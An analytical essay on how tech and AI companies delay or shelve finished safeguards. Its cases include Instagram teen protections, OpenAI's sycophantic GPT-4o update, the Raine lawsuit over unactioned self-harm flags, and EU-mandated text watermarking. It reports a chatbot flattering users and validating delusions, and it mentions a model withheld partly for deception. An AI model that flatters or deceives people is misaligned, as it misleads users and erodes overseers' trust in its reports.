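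Instagram began making new accounts private by default for children under 16 in July 2021, although Malwarebytes writes that the private default arrived in September 2024. The 2024 change extended the default to existing accounts of under-16s and to new accounts of 16- and 17-year-olds. If the allegation about 2019 is true, new users under 16 waited about two years for the default and the others waited about five.

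A second allegation concerns a filter that blurs nude images in private messages. Firstpost's *Instagram questioned over years-long delay in teen safety measures* (2026) reports that a filing unsealed that February suggests Instagram knew of the danger years before it launched the filter. Malwarebytes puts the gap at six years, from 2018 to 2024. Apple released a similar feature for its own messages in December 2021, which makes a purely technical explanation for the rest of Instagram's delay less likely. Apple's release doesn't show, however, that Meta had a working filter and withheld it.

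Instagram's Take a Break feature shows how a company can release a safeguard in a form that does little to slow its growth. The feature suggests that users pause after scrolling for a set time. At first, teenagers had to turn it on themselves. At one point only 1.8% of them used it, according to an internal Meta document that lawyers for several US states presented at a federal trial in August 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026).

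Meta had published a more flattering figure in a blog post, which said more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. Both figures can be true. If 1.8% of teenagers turn a feature on and 90% of those keep it on, about 1.6% of all teenagers have it on. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, admitted in court that Meta hadn't disclosed the low uptake.

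Mosseri told the court that the reminders had "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped". Meta made them the default for teenagers in late 2024, which he argued made the earlier figure "entirely moot". Jason Slothouber, a lawyer for Colorado, replied that Meta made this change only after the states sued in 2023. Mosseri also objected to the focus on one feature, saying that Instagram launches many safety features and tries to improve them over time (Fortune, 2026).

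He has a point, because a company that tries many things will have some failures, and a lawyer can pick the worst. Slothouber's point about timing is also weaker than it looks, since the same public concern could have led to both the lawsuit and the new default. But Meta knew how few teenagers used the feature while it was advertising the 90% figure. Other witnesses testified that Meta knew its tools for protecting teenagers were largely ineffective. That August, Meta reached a settlement with state attorneys general that *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) calls a landmark.

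### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described how it once gave favourable usage figures more weight than a safety concern. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot noticeably sycophantic. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a sycophantic model. Offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers who talk with each model before launch thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy that could check their impression. OpenAI launched the model based on the test results despite the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

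OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Training was probably part of the cause. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also used A/B tests that measured users' approval to help decide whether the model was fit for release, but such tests are badly suited to catching a fault that comes from seeking approval.

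Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the same period for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises their findings. The version OpenAI released, known internally as HH, did best in A/B tests because its users returned more often. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management went ahead to protect the engagement figures.

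OpenAI gave a milder account, writing that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. If the newspaper is right, managers overruled a team that had correctly identified the fault, which is harder to excuse than discounting a vague feeling. OpenAI published its account a week after the release and had an interest in making the warning sound weak, while former and current employees may remember their warnings as clearer than they were. In both accounts, good usage figures outweighed the judgement of experienced staff.

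OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could measure them only roughly and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and explain known limitations even for small updates.

The promise to block launches matters most. In the two-task model, better tests would make safety easier to reward, but a higher reward for growth could still crowd it out. A blocking rule works more like a minimum level of safety that applies regardless of the reward for growth. Someone still has to enforce the rule, and OpenAI appears to have done so in September 2026, when it refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of deception.

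The pressure for growth continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to the Times investigation quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This resembles the change in the worked example, where the employer raises the reward for growth but not for safety. The Times report doesn't establish that any particular safeguard suffered as a result.

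### Who takes the risk of objecting

The testers who had doubts about GPT-4o had no figures to set against the A/B results. Interview studies suggest that people who work on making AI products safer or fairer are often in this position. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. Interviewees commonly described a lack of accountability, poorly informed trade-offs against product performance, and incentives that didn't match the work they were supposed to do. Their organisations often acted only after outside pressure, such as bad press.

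Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). The workers found it hard to get attention for ethics in organisations built around product launches. They also struggled to express their concerns in the metrics managers used to set goals, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Ali and colleagues conclude that workers who raise concerns bear the risk individually, and that the risk is especially high for those from marginalised backgrounds.

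In the two-task model, an employee whose objection delays a launch could face a negative reward for safety work. The model would then predict no safety effort from anyone without a strong personal commitment to safety. A manager who shelves a safeguard runs much less risk, because few outsiders will notice.

Both studies are small, and people who volunteer to talk about AI ethics may be more frustrated than their colleagues. Neither includes the views of the managers who turned the proposals down, some of whom may have had good reasons. The interviews took place before chatbots became a large business, so conditions inside today's labs may be better or worse. The studies are good evidence that such pressures exist in a range of companies, but they can't show how often those pressures stop a finished tool.

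Seniority doesn't necessarily help an objector either. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told the US Senate in 2023 that he had raised concerns about teenagers' safety directly with Mosseri and other executives. According to Malwarebytes, he acknowledged that Meta had researched the harms extensively but questioned whether it had acted urgently enough.

### The allegations in Raine v. OpenAI

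The most serious claim that a lab had a working safeguard and didn't use it comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued that August. The following account of what OpenAI's systems detected comes from their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), and none of the sources used here shows that a court has tested it.

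The parents allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. According to the parents, OpenAI could have ended the conversations or sent them to a person for review, but its systems never stopped one. They contrast this with requests for copyrighted text, which ChatGPT refused automatically.

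If these figures are right, OpenAI had a detector that worked at least some of the time and had not connected it to any effective response. The detector also had limits, since the parents report that it gave a photograph from Adam's last day a self-harm score of 0%. A company might reasonably hesitate to act on every flag at 50% confidence, but ignoring 23 flags above 90% from one user is much harder to defend, particularly if, as the parents allege, ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16.

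How to respond to a flag is a separate question. If ChatGPT simply ended the conversation, a person in crisis might be left with nobody to talk to, and human review would expose very private messages to strangers. These risks are good reasons to design the response carefully, and perhaps to prefer a helpline message or a call to a parent over a refusal, but they don't justify having no response beyond what the chatbot writes.

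The parents also criticise OpenAI's tests in their complaint. They cite the company's safety report on a later model, GPT-5, and say that GPT-4o scored 100% on one category of self-harm questions when testers asked a single question, but 73.5% in longer conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could be less reliable in long exchanges. A safeguard can therefore look finished because it has passed a test that doesn't resemble the way people use the model.

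The parents attribute all this to a preference for engagement. They point out that OpenAI's published rules required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm until May 2024, when the company replaced that rule with one that kept the conversation going. The court can check the record of the rule change, but the parents are inferring the motive. OpenAI might have concluded that a flat refusal harms a distressed person more than a careful reply does.

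In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied responsibility, saying that a full reading of the chat history showed ChatGPT hadn't caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. A longer version of the report in Carrier Management (2025) adds that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and people he trusted.

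This answer bears more on whether ChatGPT caused the death, which the court has to decide, than on why hundreds of flags led to no intervention from outside the conversation. Both sides could be right about the facts, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times while a separate detector raises alarms that nobody acts on. The full transcripts would help settle this. OpenAI submitted them under seal. In December, OpenAI (2025) reported that the family wanted only part of them to stay sealed.

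The case is now one of the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, which one court handles together, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), so the litigation was still at an early stage. In October four more families and individuals sued, and their lawyers expected those cases to join the same proceeding. Eight state attorneys general also filed separate suits that month, mainly accusing OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, as Bernard and Hendrix report.

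### When a fall in use means a worse product

People use a product less when it gets worse, so these cases may not all show a company choosing growth over people's welfare. A filter that blocks harmless questions will reduce visits, and so will a chatbot that answers a sad message with a form letter. In such cases the growth figures are evidence of what users want, and a company that ignored them would be failing its users.

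OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update did well in A/B tests, but the company soon concluded that it was bad for people, so higher use doesn't prove that a product is better. Yet after OpenAI introduced stricter safeguards with GPT-5, many users complained that they missed the older model's friendly manner, and the company brought back a warmer tone. Some of these users may have been dependent on flattery, but others probably just preferred a friendly model, and a safeguard that made ChatGPT cold for everyone would have been poorly designed.

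Facebook's test is ambiguous in the same way. Users had described the posts as bad for the world, so hiding them probably didn't make the feed worse in every respect. But a user who thinks a post is bad for the world may still want to know that a politician wrote it.

A company could distinguish the two explanations with data that it already has or could easily collect:

| What to measure | If the product got worse | If the safeguard did its job |
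|---|---|---|
| Which visits disappear | All kinds, including useful ones | Mostly the kind the safeguard targets, such as late-night scrolling |
| What people choose after trying both versions, with no default | Most turn the safeguard off | Most keep it |
| How satisfied people are several months later | Less than the comparison group | As much or more |
| How often the harm occurs | About as often as before | Less often |

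None of these is enough by itself. The choice test would mislead a company about GPT-4o, where users preferred the flattering version, and about anyone who finds an app hard to put down. It also leaves out people who don't use the product. Data on harm are the most relevant but the slowest to collect, because serious harm is rare. The company should withdraw or redesign the safeguard if visits of all kinds fall, people turn it off and the harm continues. If the lost visits are mostly late-night scrolling and teenagers report sleeping better, the fall in use is part of the benefit.

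Take a Break would be a good place to start. When teenagers had to turn the reminders on, hardly any did, perhaps because they disliked the idea or never found the setting. Since late 2024 the reminders have been on by default, so Meta can see how many teenagers turn them off and whether those who keep them scroll less at night. Teenagers may keep a default they don't want, so Meta would also need to ask some of them to choose. Its disclosures so far give little reason to expect these results soon. Mosseri couldn't recall in court whether Meta had ever published the share of teenagers' accounts with parental controls turned on.

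## Competitors, EU law and the watermark releases of 2026

A safeguard that puts some users off hurts a company more if those users can move to a rival without it. In the April 2023 survey that Willison quotes, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users expected to use it less if it watermarked its text and a rival did not. EU law has since changed this by requiring all the main chatbots to mark their text from August 2026.

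### Why neither company wants to mark first

An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Companies A and B each earn 100 when neither watermarks its text. Watermarking earns a company an extra 5, perhaps through goodwill from schools and governments. A company that watermarks alone also loses 20 because some of its users leave. Its rival gains 15 of that, and the other 5 is lost because a few people stop using chatbots.

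| | B doesn't mark | B marks |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't mark** | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 115, B earns 85 |
| **A marks** | A earns 85, B earns 115 | A earns 105, B earns 105 |

If B doesn't use a watermark, A earns 100 without one and 85 with one. If B does, A earns 115 without a watermark and 105 with one. A therefore does better without a watermark whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up with 100, although each would earn 105 if both used watermarks. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to use watermarks would be fragile, since either company could gain 10 by breaking it.

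Now suppose a law imposes an expected penalty P on any company that doesn't mark. If its rival marks, a company will mark too when 115 − P is less than 105, so P must be above 10. If its rival doesn't mark, the company will mark only when 100 − P is less than 85, so P must be above 15. With a penalty above 15, both companies mark whatever they expect of each other. Between 10 and 15, each marks only if it expects the other to, so a public pledge could persuade both to mark. Because P is an expected penalty, a fine of 30 that the authorities impose half the time counts as 15.

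The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking its marking rule. If the 100 in the table were a large company's turnover, a single maximum fine would be 3, too little to change either company's choice. Real companies also risk repeated fines, bad publicity and the loss of European business customers who need marked text to meet their own duties. The real loss of users may also be much smaller than 20.

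Open-weight models make the rule less effective. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. InfoQ notes that a watermark such as Anthropic's operates only in the software that draws each token. People who run their own copy of a model can therefore leave the watermark out.

Suppose that when A and B both mark, each loses x to unmarked open-weight models. If x is 3, each earns 102, still more than the original 100. If x is 8, each earns 97, and both have a reason to lobby against the law. A company that broke the law would keep those users, so when x is 8, the penalty needed to deter it while its rival complies rises from 10 to 18. The people most willing to switch probably include those most determined to hide their AI use, so the share of deceptive text that carries a mark could fall faster than the companies' share of users.

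### Google marked Gemini's text before it had to

Google's behaviour doesn't fit the table. In May 2024 it announced that it would watermark text from the app and website of its chatbot, Gemini, more than two years before the EU rule applied. OpenAI's staff were still debating their own watermark the following month, after a large rival had already adopted one.

Google's method, SynthID-Text, runs a knockout tournament for each token. The server draws a set of candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities and pairs them off. It scores each candidate using a secret key and the last few tokens. The higher-scoring candidate in each pair advances, and ties are broken at random. The final winner becomes the next token. The detector recalculates the scores, much as in Aaronson's scheme.

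In a single round, the model might be equally likely to call the weather "overcast" or "grey". If the key favours "overcast", that word wins unless both candidates are "grey", so it has a 75% chance. The key favours "grey" just as often, so each word's chance averages 50%, as it does with textGrain.

Google DeepMind tested the method on real users and published the results in Nature in 2024. It sent a share of Gemini's traffic to a watermarked version of the model and compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for the ordinary version, using about 20 million responses. Anthropic, which uses a version of the same technique, reports that the test found no statistically significant difference in ratings, and that human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

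A test of that size could detect a change of about 0.01 percentage points in the thumbs-up rate, assuming that half of the responses carried the mark and one in 100 earned a thumbs-up. The test is strong evidence that watermarks don't spoil the writing. But users were rating answers, and most presumably didn't know whether theirs were watermarked, so the test doesn't show how people react when they learn that someone could identify their text, which was the subject of OpenAI's survey.

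Google may have had less to lose than OpenAI. In the table, marking alone makes sense for a company if the goodwill is worth more than the lost users. Hardly any users would leave over a mark that they can't see and teachers can't check. Google also runs a search engine that must handle large amounts of machine-written text, so it may gain more than OpenAI from recognising some of it.

Access to Google's detector has grown slowly. Google released the SynthID-Text code in 2024, including a version for the widely used Hugging Face software. Other developers can use the code to mark and check their own models' text, but they can't check Gemini's without Google's key. In May 2025 Google announced SynthID Detector, a website that would check text, images, audio and video. It opened the site to early testers and started a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers.

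### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act applies to providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text. According to the European Commission, these providers must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. A visible label such as "written by AI" is therefore not enough. Information Age reports that very short text is exempt.

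The Act sets no minimum detection rate. It requires the technical solution to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", as quoted in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. A provider can therefore argue that a weak watermark is the best that is technically feasible. OpenAI's textGrain may well satisfy this standard even though it loses most of its detections once someone replaces a quarter of the words, but regulators have had little time to test the argument.

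The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period that the EU had added only weeks earlier. The European Parliament passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, on 16 June, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, passed it on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, while newer ones had to comply at once, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

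That distinction is hard to apply because companies keep putting new models into old products. Anthropic applies it by model, so each Claude model launched from 2 August carries marks from its first day. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but did not announce a text watermark until 5 October. OpenAI had to mark the model's text from September if each new model counts as a new system, but had until December if the system is ChatGPT.

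### The code of practice and its signatories

On 10 June 2026 the European Commission published a code of practice on how to comply with the law. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes it as voluntary and says that signatories commit to several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, judged it adequate. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies, but the law also binds companies that don't sign.

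About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. The Commission's list later showed 95 signatories for the section on providers and 192 for the section on deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, with some names on both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. As of September 2026, xAI, Amazon, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. DeepSeek and Alibaba matter for the competition problem because they publish popular open-weight models. Mistral publishes such models too, so not all developers of open models are outside the code.

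In the example, a public pledge changes behaviour only when each company's main doubt is whether the other will mark its output. The code could have eased that doubt, since by the end of July each of the largest Western labs could see that most of its rivals had signed. But they signed only days before a legal duty took effect, so their signatures are little evidence of what they would have done without that duty.

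Some signatories had reservations. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, wrote that more regulatory complexity could undermine Europe's competitiveness goals and that overlapping labels might confuse the people the rules are meant to help. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), published the day after the code appeared, welcomed the code but asked that it stay flexible about the limits of current techniques. OpenAI's list of its current work covered metadata and watermarks for images, but no text watermark.

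### How the four companies responded

Anthropic announced in August that text from new Claude models would carry a watermark everywhere the company offers them. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* that the company had not yet explained how outsiders would detect the marks. By early December, all 19 models in Anthropic's public list supported text marking in the company's own products, including models from before August. Six of the older models may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes certain settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the word choice is.

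Anthropic's stated reason for marking text worldwide is practical, though the scope makes it look bolder than OpenAI. It wrote in August that it didn't "yet have a durable way to scope it by region" and that it would keep evaluating other approaches. A user in Brazil therefore gets marked text because of a European law and an engineering difficulty, and Anthropic could still change this.

OpenAI took longer to commit to watermarking text. In early August it told ChatGPT users that it planned to extend its provenance signals to text but gave no date or method, according to Information Age. In October it announced that eligible users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, on all plans in the EU would get watermarked text "over the coming weeks". In a passage quoted by the software developer Reece (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was not making the watermark a global default and that the regional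 approach gave it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback".

Developers who build products on OpenAI's models through its API can switch the watermark on for certain models in any country, but it is off by default. Rijo reports that OpenAI's documents do not list those models or the criteria that make a ChatGPT user's text eligible for the watermark. OpenAI also plans to open-source the technology. It is unclear whether the company had finished the EU rollout when the transition period ended on 2 December.

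The two companies also differ over who may use their detectors. Anthropic offers a private preview to regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, civil society groups, educational organisations and some businesses that must check their own output. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case. A university could therefore apply to check an essay for Claude's mark but might not qualify to check it for ChatGPT's. In 2024, OpenAI's staff had considered giving educators access.

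Meta signed the code in July. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) presents this as a continuation of the company's labelling of AI-generated content since February 2024. Reinisch also mentions a research demo of a tool that checks whether an image came from Meta AI. It is unclear whether text from Meta's chatbot carries a watermark.

| Company | Where it marks text | Who can check text |
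|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini app and website, announced in May 2024 | Early testers and people admitted from a waiting list, as announced in May 2025 |
| Anthropic | Worldwide, on all listed models by December 2026 | Eligible organisations, in a private preview |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible EU users, announced in October 2026; optional for API customers anywhere | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves |
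| Meta | Unclear | Unclear; its research demo covers images |

### Whether marked products have lost users

The 2026 releases could test the 2023 survey, but there is no good public evidence yet on whether marked products have lost users. Anthropic's two accounts of its watermark give no usage figures. Some people dislike the idea. Reece, for example, called the whole effort "largely misguided" and hoped that OpenAI would not extend it. Complaints like this show that others share the survey respondents' view, but not how many people act on it.

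Claude outside the EU comes closest to the situation in the survey question. Anthropic has watermarked Claude's text there since August, while text from its rival ChatGPT has not been watermarked. Anthropic could check whether use fell after each model gained the watermark among people with the most reason to care, such as students. The comparison would be rough because the company introduced watermarking along with new models, and people may have started or stopped using Claude because of the models themselves.

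OpenAI can answer a different question more cleanly by comparing ChatGPT's growth in the EU with its growth elsewhere, before and after the rollout. If use had been growing at 5% a quarter in both places and then slowed to 3% in the EU alone, the watermark would be a plausible cause of the slowdown. But OpenAI's large rivals in the EU have the same duty to mark, so the comparison would mainly show how people behave when they have few unmarked alternatives, and a small effect would not prove the survey wrong.

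Many users also may not know about the watermark, since it is invisible and few people can use the detector. The survey's respondents had just been told about one. If use doesn't fall in 2026, it may be because people don't mind the watermark, haven't noticed it, or haven't yet been accused of anything. The companies would need to follow users long enough to see what happens after teachers and employers start checking text.

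### How much of the change the law explains

The strongest evidence that the EU's AI Act caused OpenAI's release is that ChatGPT marks text by default for users in France but not for users in Canada. The company, the technology and the date are the same, and the law is the obvious difference. OpenAI also cites compliance with the Act as its reason for extending its provenance work to text. The timing fits, since OpenAI had a finished text watermark by about August 2023 but released one only after the duty took effect. Anthropic also cites compliance as the reason for its own watermark, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) describes the companies' moves as a shift driven by regulation.

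Better technology is a weaker explanation. OpenAI reports that textGrain matched or outperformed the other methods it tested, including SynthID for text, but gives no figures. Such progress may have made compliance easier. But a better watermark works equally well in Canada and France, and in October OpenAI still described text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. A lab that wanted a usable method could also have adopted the one Google published in 2024, as Anthropic later did.

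OpenAI's wider work on provenance is another possible cause. The company began adding Google's SynthID watermark to its images in May 2026 and to audio in July. Text could simply have been next, especially as OpenAI had said in 2024 that it was giving priority to audio and visual content. The original version of its May post doesn't mention the AI Act. However, Article 50(2) covers images and audio too, and the Act had been law since 2024, so the approaching deadline may have prompted all three steps. OpenAI's metadata for images, which dates from early 2024, is better evidence that it would have done some of this anyway.

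Companies may also want watermarks to help them catch competitors that copy their models by training on their output. Researchers have found that a model trained on another model's watermarked text can inherit a detectable trace of the mark. This might become a good commercial reason to mark text everywhere, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI left the watermark off by default outside the EU, where much of that copying would presumably happen.

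The law explains Google's early start less well, since no duty applied in May 2024. But the European Parliament had approved the Act two months before Google's announcement, and a company that expects a duty has a reason to prepare for it. A lab could mark text before it was required to, as Google did, but it is unclear what Google would have done if no such law had been on the way.

A law like this can work by compelling each company directly or by removing the fear that rivals will stay unmarked. OpenAI's decision to leave its text unmarked outside the EU suggests that the law worked mainly by compulsion. By October, Google and Anthropic were both marking text in other parts of the world, so OpenAI could have joined them without being the only large lab with a watermark. Staying unmarked while rivals mark their text is the most profitable position in the invented table. OpenAI could answer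 that it wanted to try a new tool in one region first, and that open-weight models and some other competitors remain unmarked everywhere.

The companies' next decisions will help distinguish between these explanations. If OpenAI extends the default to countries that don't require it, its talk of a regional trial will look sincere. If Anthropic finds a reliable way to limit marking by region and then restricts marking to the EU, its worldwide release will look like a by-product of the law.

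## Internal rules that make a release decision accountable

EU law now requires companies to mark their chatbots' text as AI-generated, but most safeguards aren't required by law, so whether people get them depends on the company's own procedures. A release decision is accountable if a named person must justify it to someone who can question them and impose consequences.

By this definition, neither OpenAI's handling of its watermark nor Meta's of parental controls was accountable. In its August 2024 statement, OpenAI gave reasons for holding the watermark back but didn't say whose decision it was. Meta's staff named Mark Zuckerberg as the decision-maker, but he controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so nobody inside the company could have penalised him for a bad decision.

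### A named owner and a deadline

The simplest rule is to name one executive for each finished safeguard and set a deadline, perhaps 90 days away, for that person to decide whether to release it fully, partly or not at all. If the executive misses the deadline, the decision passes to their superior. This addresses delays that occur because nobody has to decide. A finished watermark, for example, would have a deadline and a decision-maker, as a planned model launch already does.

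One person should own the release decision. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) quotes a common complaint about systems with many overseers: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". He advises AI companies not to split responsibility for managing risk between executives.

A deadline achieves little if the owner has no staff, as may have happened with OpenAI's Media Manager. Owners also change jobs, so the duty has to pass automatically to their successors. If the owner is a product manager judged on growth, the deadline may only lead them to reject the mechanism sooner. That would still be better than leaving the decision open, because it would be clear who decided and when.

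### A decision record that keeps dissent

A decision record is a dated document stating who decided, on what evidence, who dissented and what would change the decision. It guards against people reconstructing their reasons later. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI and the New York Times gave different accounts of how clearly staff had warned against the release. If the testers had written down their objections in their own words at the time, the company could have settled the question quickly.

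People can undermine a decision record by writing it afterwards, filling it with vague phrases such as "we weighed the risks and benefits", or holding the real discussion by phone. A company can prevent late writing by locking each record on the day of the decision and dating every later change. It can discourage vagueness by requiring each record to name a number or event that would change the decision, but it can't do much about phone calls. Signing a dissent is also risky, so junior staff may need to object through a senior colleague.

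### Release unless someone refuses

Under a release default, the lab releases a finished safeguard on its deadline unless an authorised person signs a refusal with reasons. A committee therefore can't block a release by failing to decide. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alarms similarly makes the safer action the default.

The default is only as good as the tools it lets through. Suppose that, of the tools on which nobody would otherwise decide, a share q would do good and the rest would do harm. If a good tool brings a benefit B and a bad one does harm H, releasing them all is better than releasing none when

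q·B > (1 − q)·H, or q > H/(B + H).

Suppose undecided tools are fully released by default, and a bad tool does three times as much harm as a good one does good. More than 75% of those tools must then be good for the default to do more good than harm. If the default is instead a limited trial that stops bad tools early, so that a bad tool does only half as much harm as a good one does good, the threshold falls to about 33%. This makes a limited trial a much safer default than a full release. For OpenAI's watermark, a trial could have meant marking a share of ChatGPT's text and giving the detector only to a few research groups.

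The easiest way around this rule is to never call a tool finished. A company can always say it is still researching alternatives, as OpenAI did in 2024. To prevent this, the company would have to set a pass mark before testing begins and let someone outside the product team certify that the tool has met it. Managers could also use the same wording for every refusal, which is a reason to make refusals expire after, say, six months.

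A release default might also backfire, because managers who fear a tool's release may stop funding it before it is finished. Outsiders would find that even harder to detect than shelving. No rule about finished tools would have helped with Meta's parental controls, which the company apparently hadn't built.

Some rules adapt ordinary management practice to shelved safeguards: assigning each safeguard an owner with a deadline, recording decisions, and setting a release default. There is no public evidence that an AI company has tried these measures for this purpose. Separate safety staff, board oversight and internal audit have a longer history in other industries.

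### Safety staff outside the product line

The "three lines of defence" model divides responsibility for risk among three groups. The first line, the managers who build and sell the product, is also responsible for its risks. The second line, which includes risk, legal and compliance staff, helps the first line and challenges its decisions. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

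Schuett argues that the model could reveal risks that nobody manages, including those that two teams each think the other is handling. He is mainly concerned with companies that release dangerous systems, but the argument also applies to safeguards that never ship. A second-line team that kept a list of risks could have included people passing off ChatGPT's text as their own, and noted that OpenAI had built a control for this but wasn't using it.

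The team should not report to the head of the product, or its pay and promotion will depend on the growth it is supposed to question. In the earlier two-task example, removing the reward for growth would raise the worker's safety effort from 0.12 units to 0.5.

Critics of the model point out that second-line staff often sit too close to the people who make the profits, lack the expertise to challenge them, and see only what the first line shows them. Safeguards pose another difficulty, because independence from the product team removes one reason for delay but doesn't give anyone a reason to release. A lawyer who gets blamed for a false accusation, but gets no credit for the cheating a watermark prevents, will prefer to wait even if she has no interest in growth.

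In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of respondents said their organisation followed the model. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, and banks' enthusiasm for it after the 2008 financial crisis is weak evidence that it works.

### NASA after the Columbia accident

NASA's experience is a more detailed example of independent safety staff. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts, because insulating foam had damaged its left wing during launch. Engineers had wanted images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers cancelled a request to the Defense Department for images after finding no official requirement for them.

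The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) blamed the loss of the shuttle on NASA's organisation as well as on the foam that struck its wing. The shuttle programme's managers were responsible for cost and schedule, and could also waive the technical requirements that protected the crew. Worried engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the managers should have had to show that it was safe. The Board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the requirements and have sole power to waive them. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

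NASA made its chief engineer the technical authority, and he delegated the power to senior engineers. In 2005 the task group reviewing NASA's preparations for flying again accepted the agency's plan for this authority. NASA later reorganised it around the engineering departments at its field centres.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two officials recorded their objections but didn't appeal. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

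Most risky launches succeed, so one safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right. But he had to overrule two named officials and explain his decision publicly. Columbia's engineers were never overruled in this way, because their concerns weakened as they passed up the hierarchy.

The independence did not last everywhere. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the programme building NASA's new rocket and crew capsule. It found that some officials with technical authority over engineering and safety also had programme duties, which again gave them an interest in cost and schedule. The office recommended separating the roles.

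NASA's technical authority was meant to stop unsafe launches. A body with the same powers at an AI company could block a dangerous model, but for a finished watermark it would only be another group that could block its release. A shelved safeguard is more like the images of Columbia's wing than like the launch, because the images were a precaution that engineers wanted but could not order. Independent safety staff who are supposed to help with shelved tools therefore need the power to order at least a trial.

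### Directors and ethics boards

Directors depend on executives for most of their information, and Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, warns that executives may tell the board only what they think it wants to hear. He cites the example of OpenAI, whose directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information. The directors then had to resign after staff and the public objected. Schuett cautions that many details aren't public and that better information might not have changed the outcome.

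A board committee with direct access to staff could interview any employee without a manager present. It could also ask for a list of finished safeguards that the company hasn't released, so the board would learn about a tool even if no executive had decided whether to release it. Management can defeat this arrangement by choosing compliant directors or giving them too much to read, and staff won't speak freely if they expect their managers to find out.

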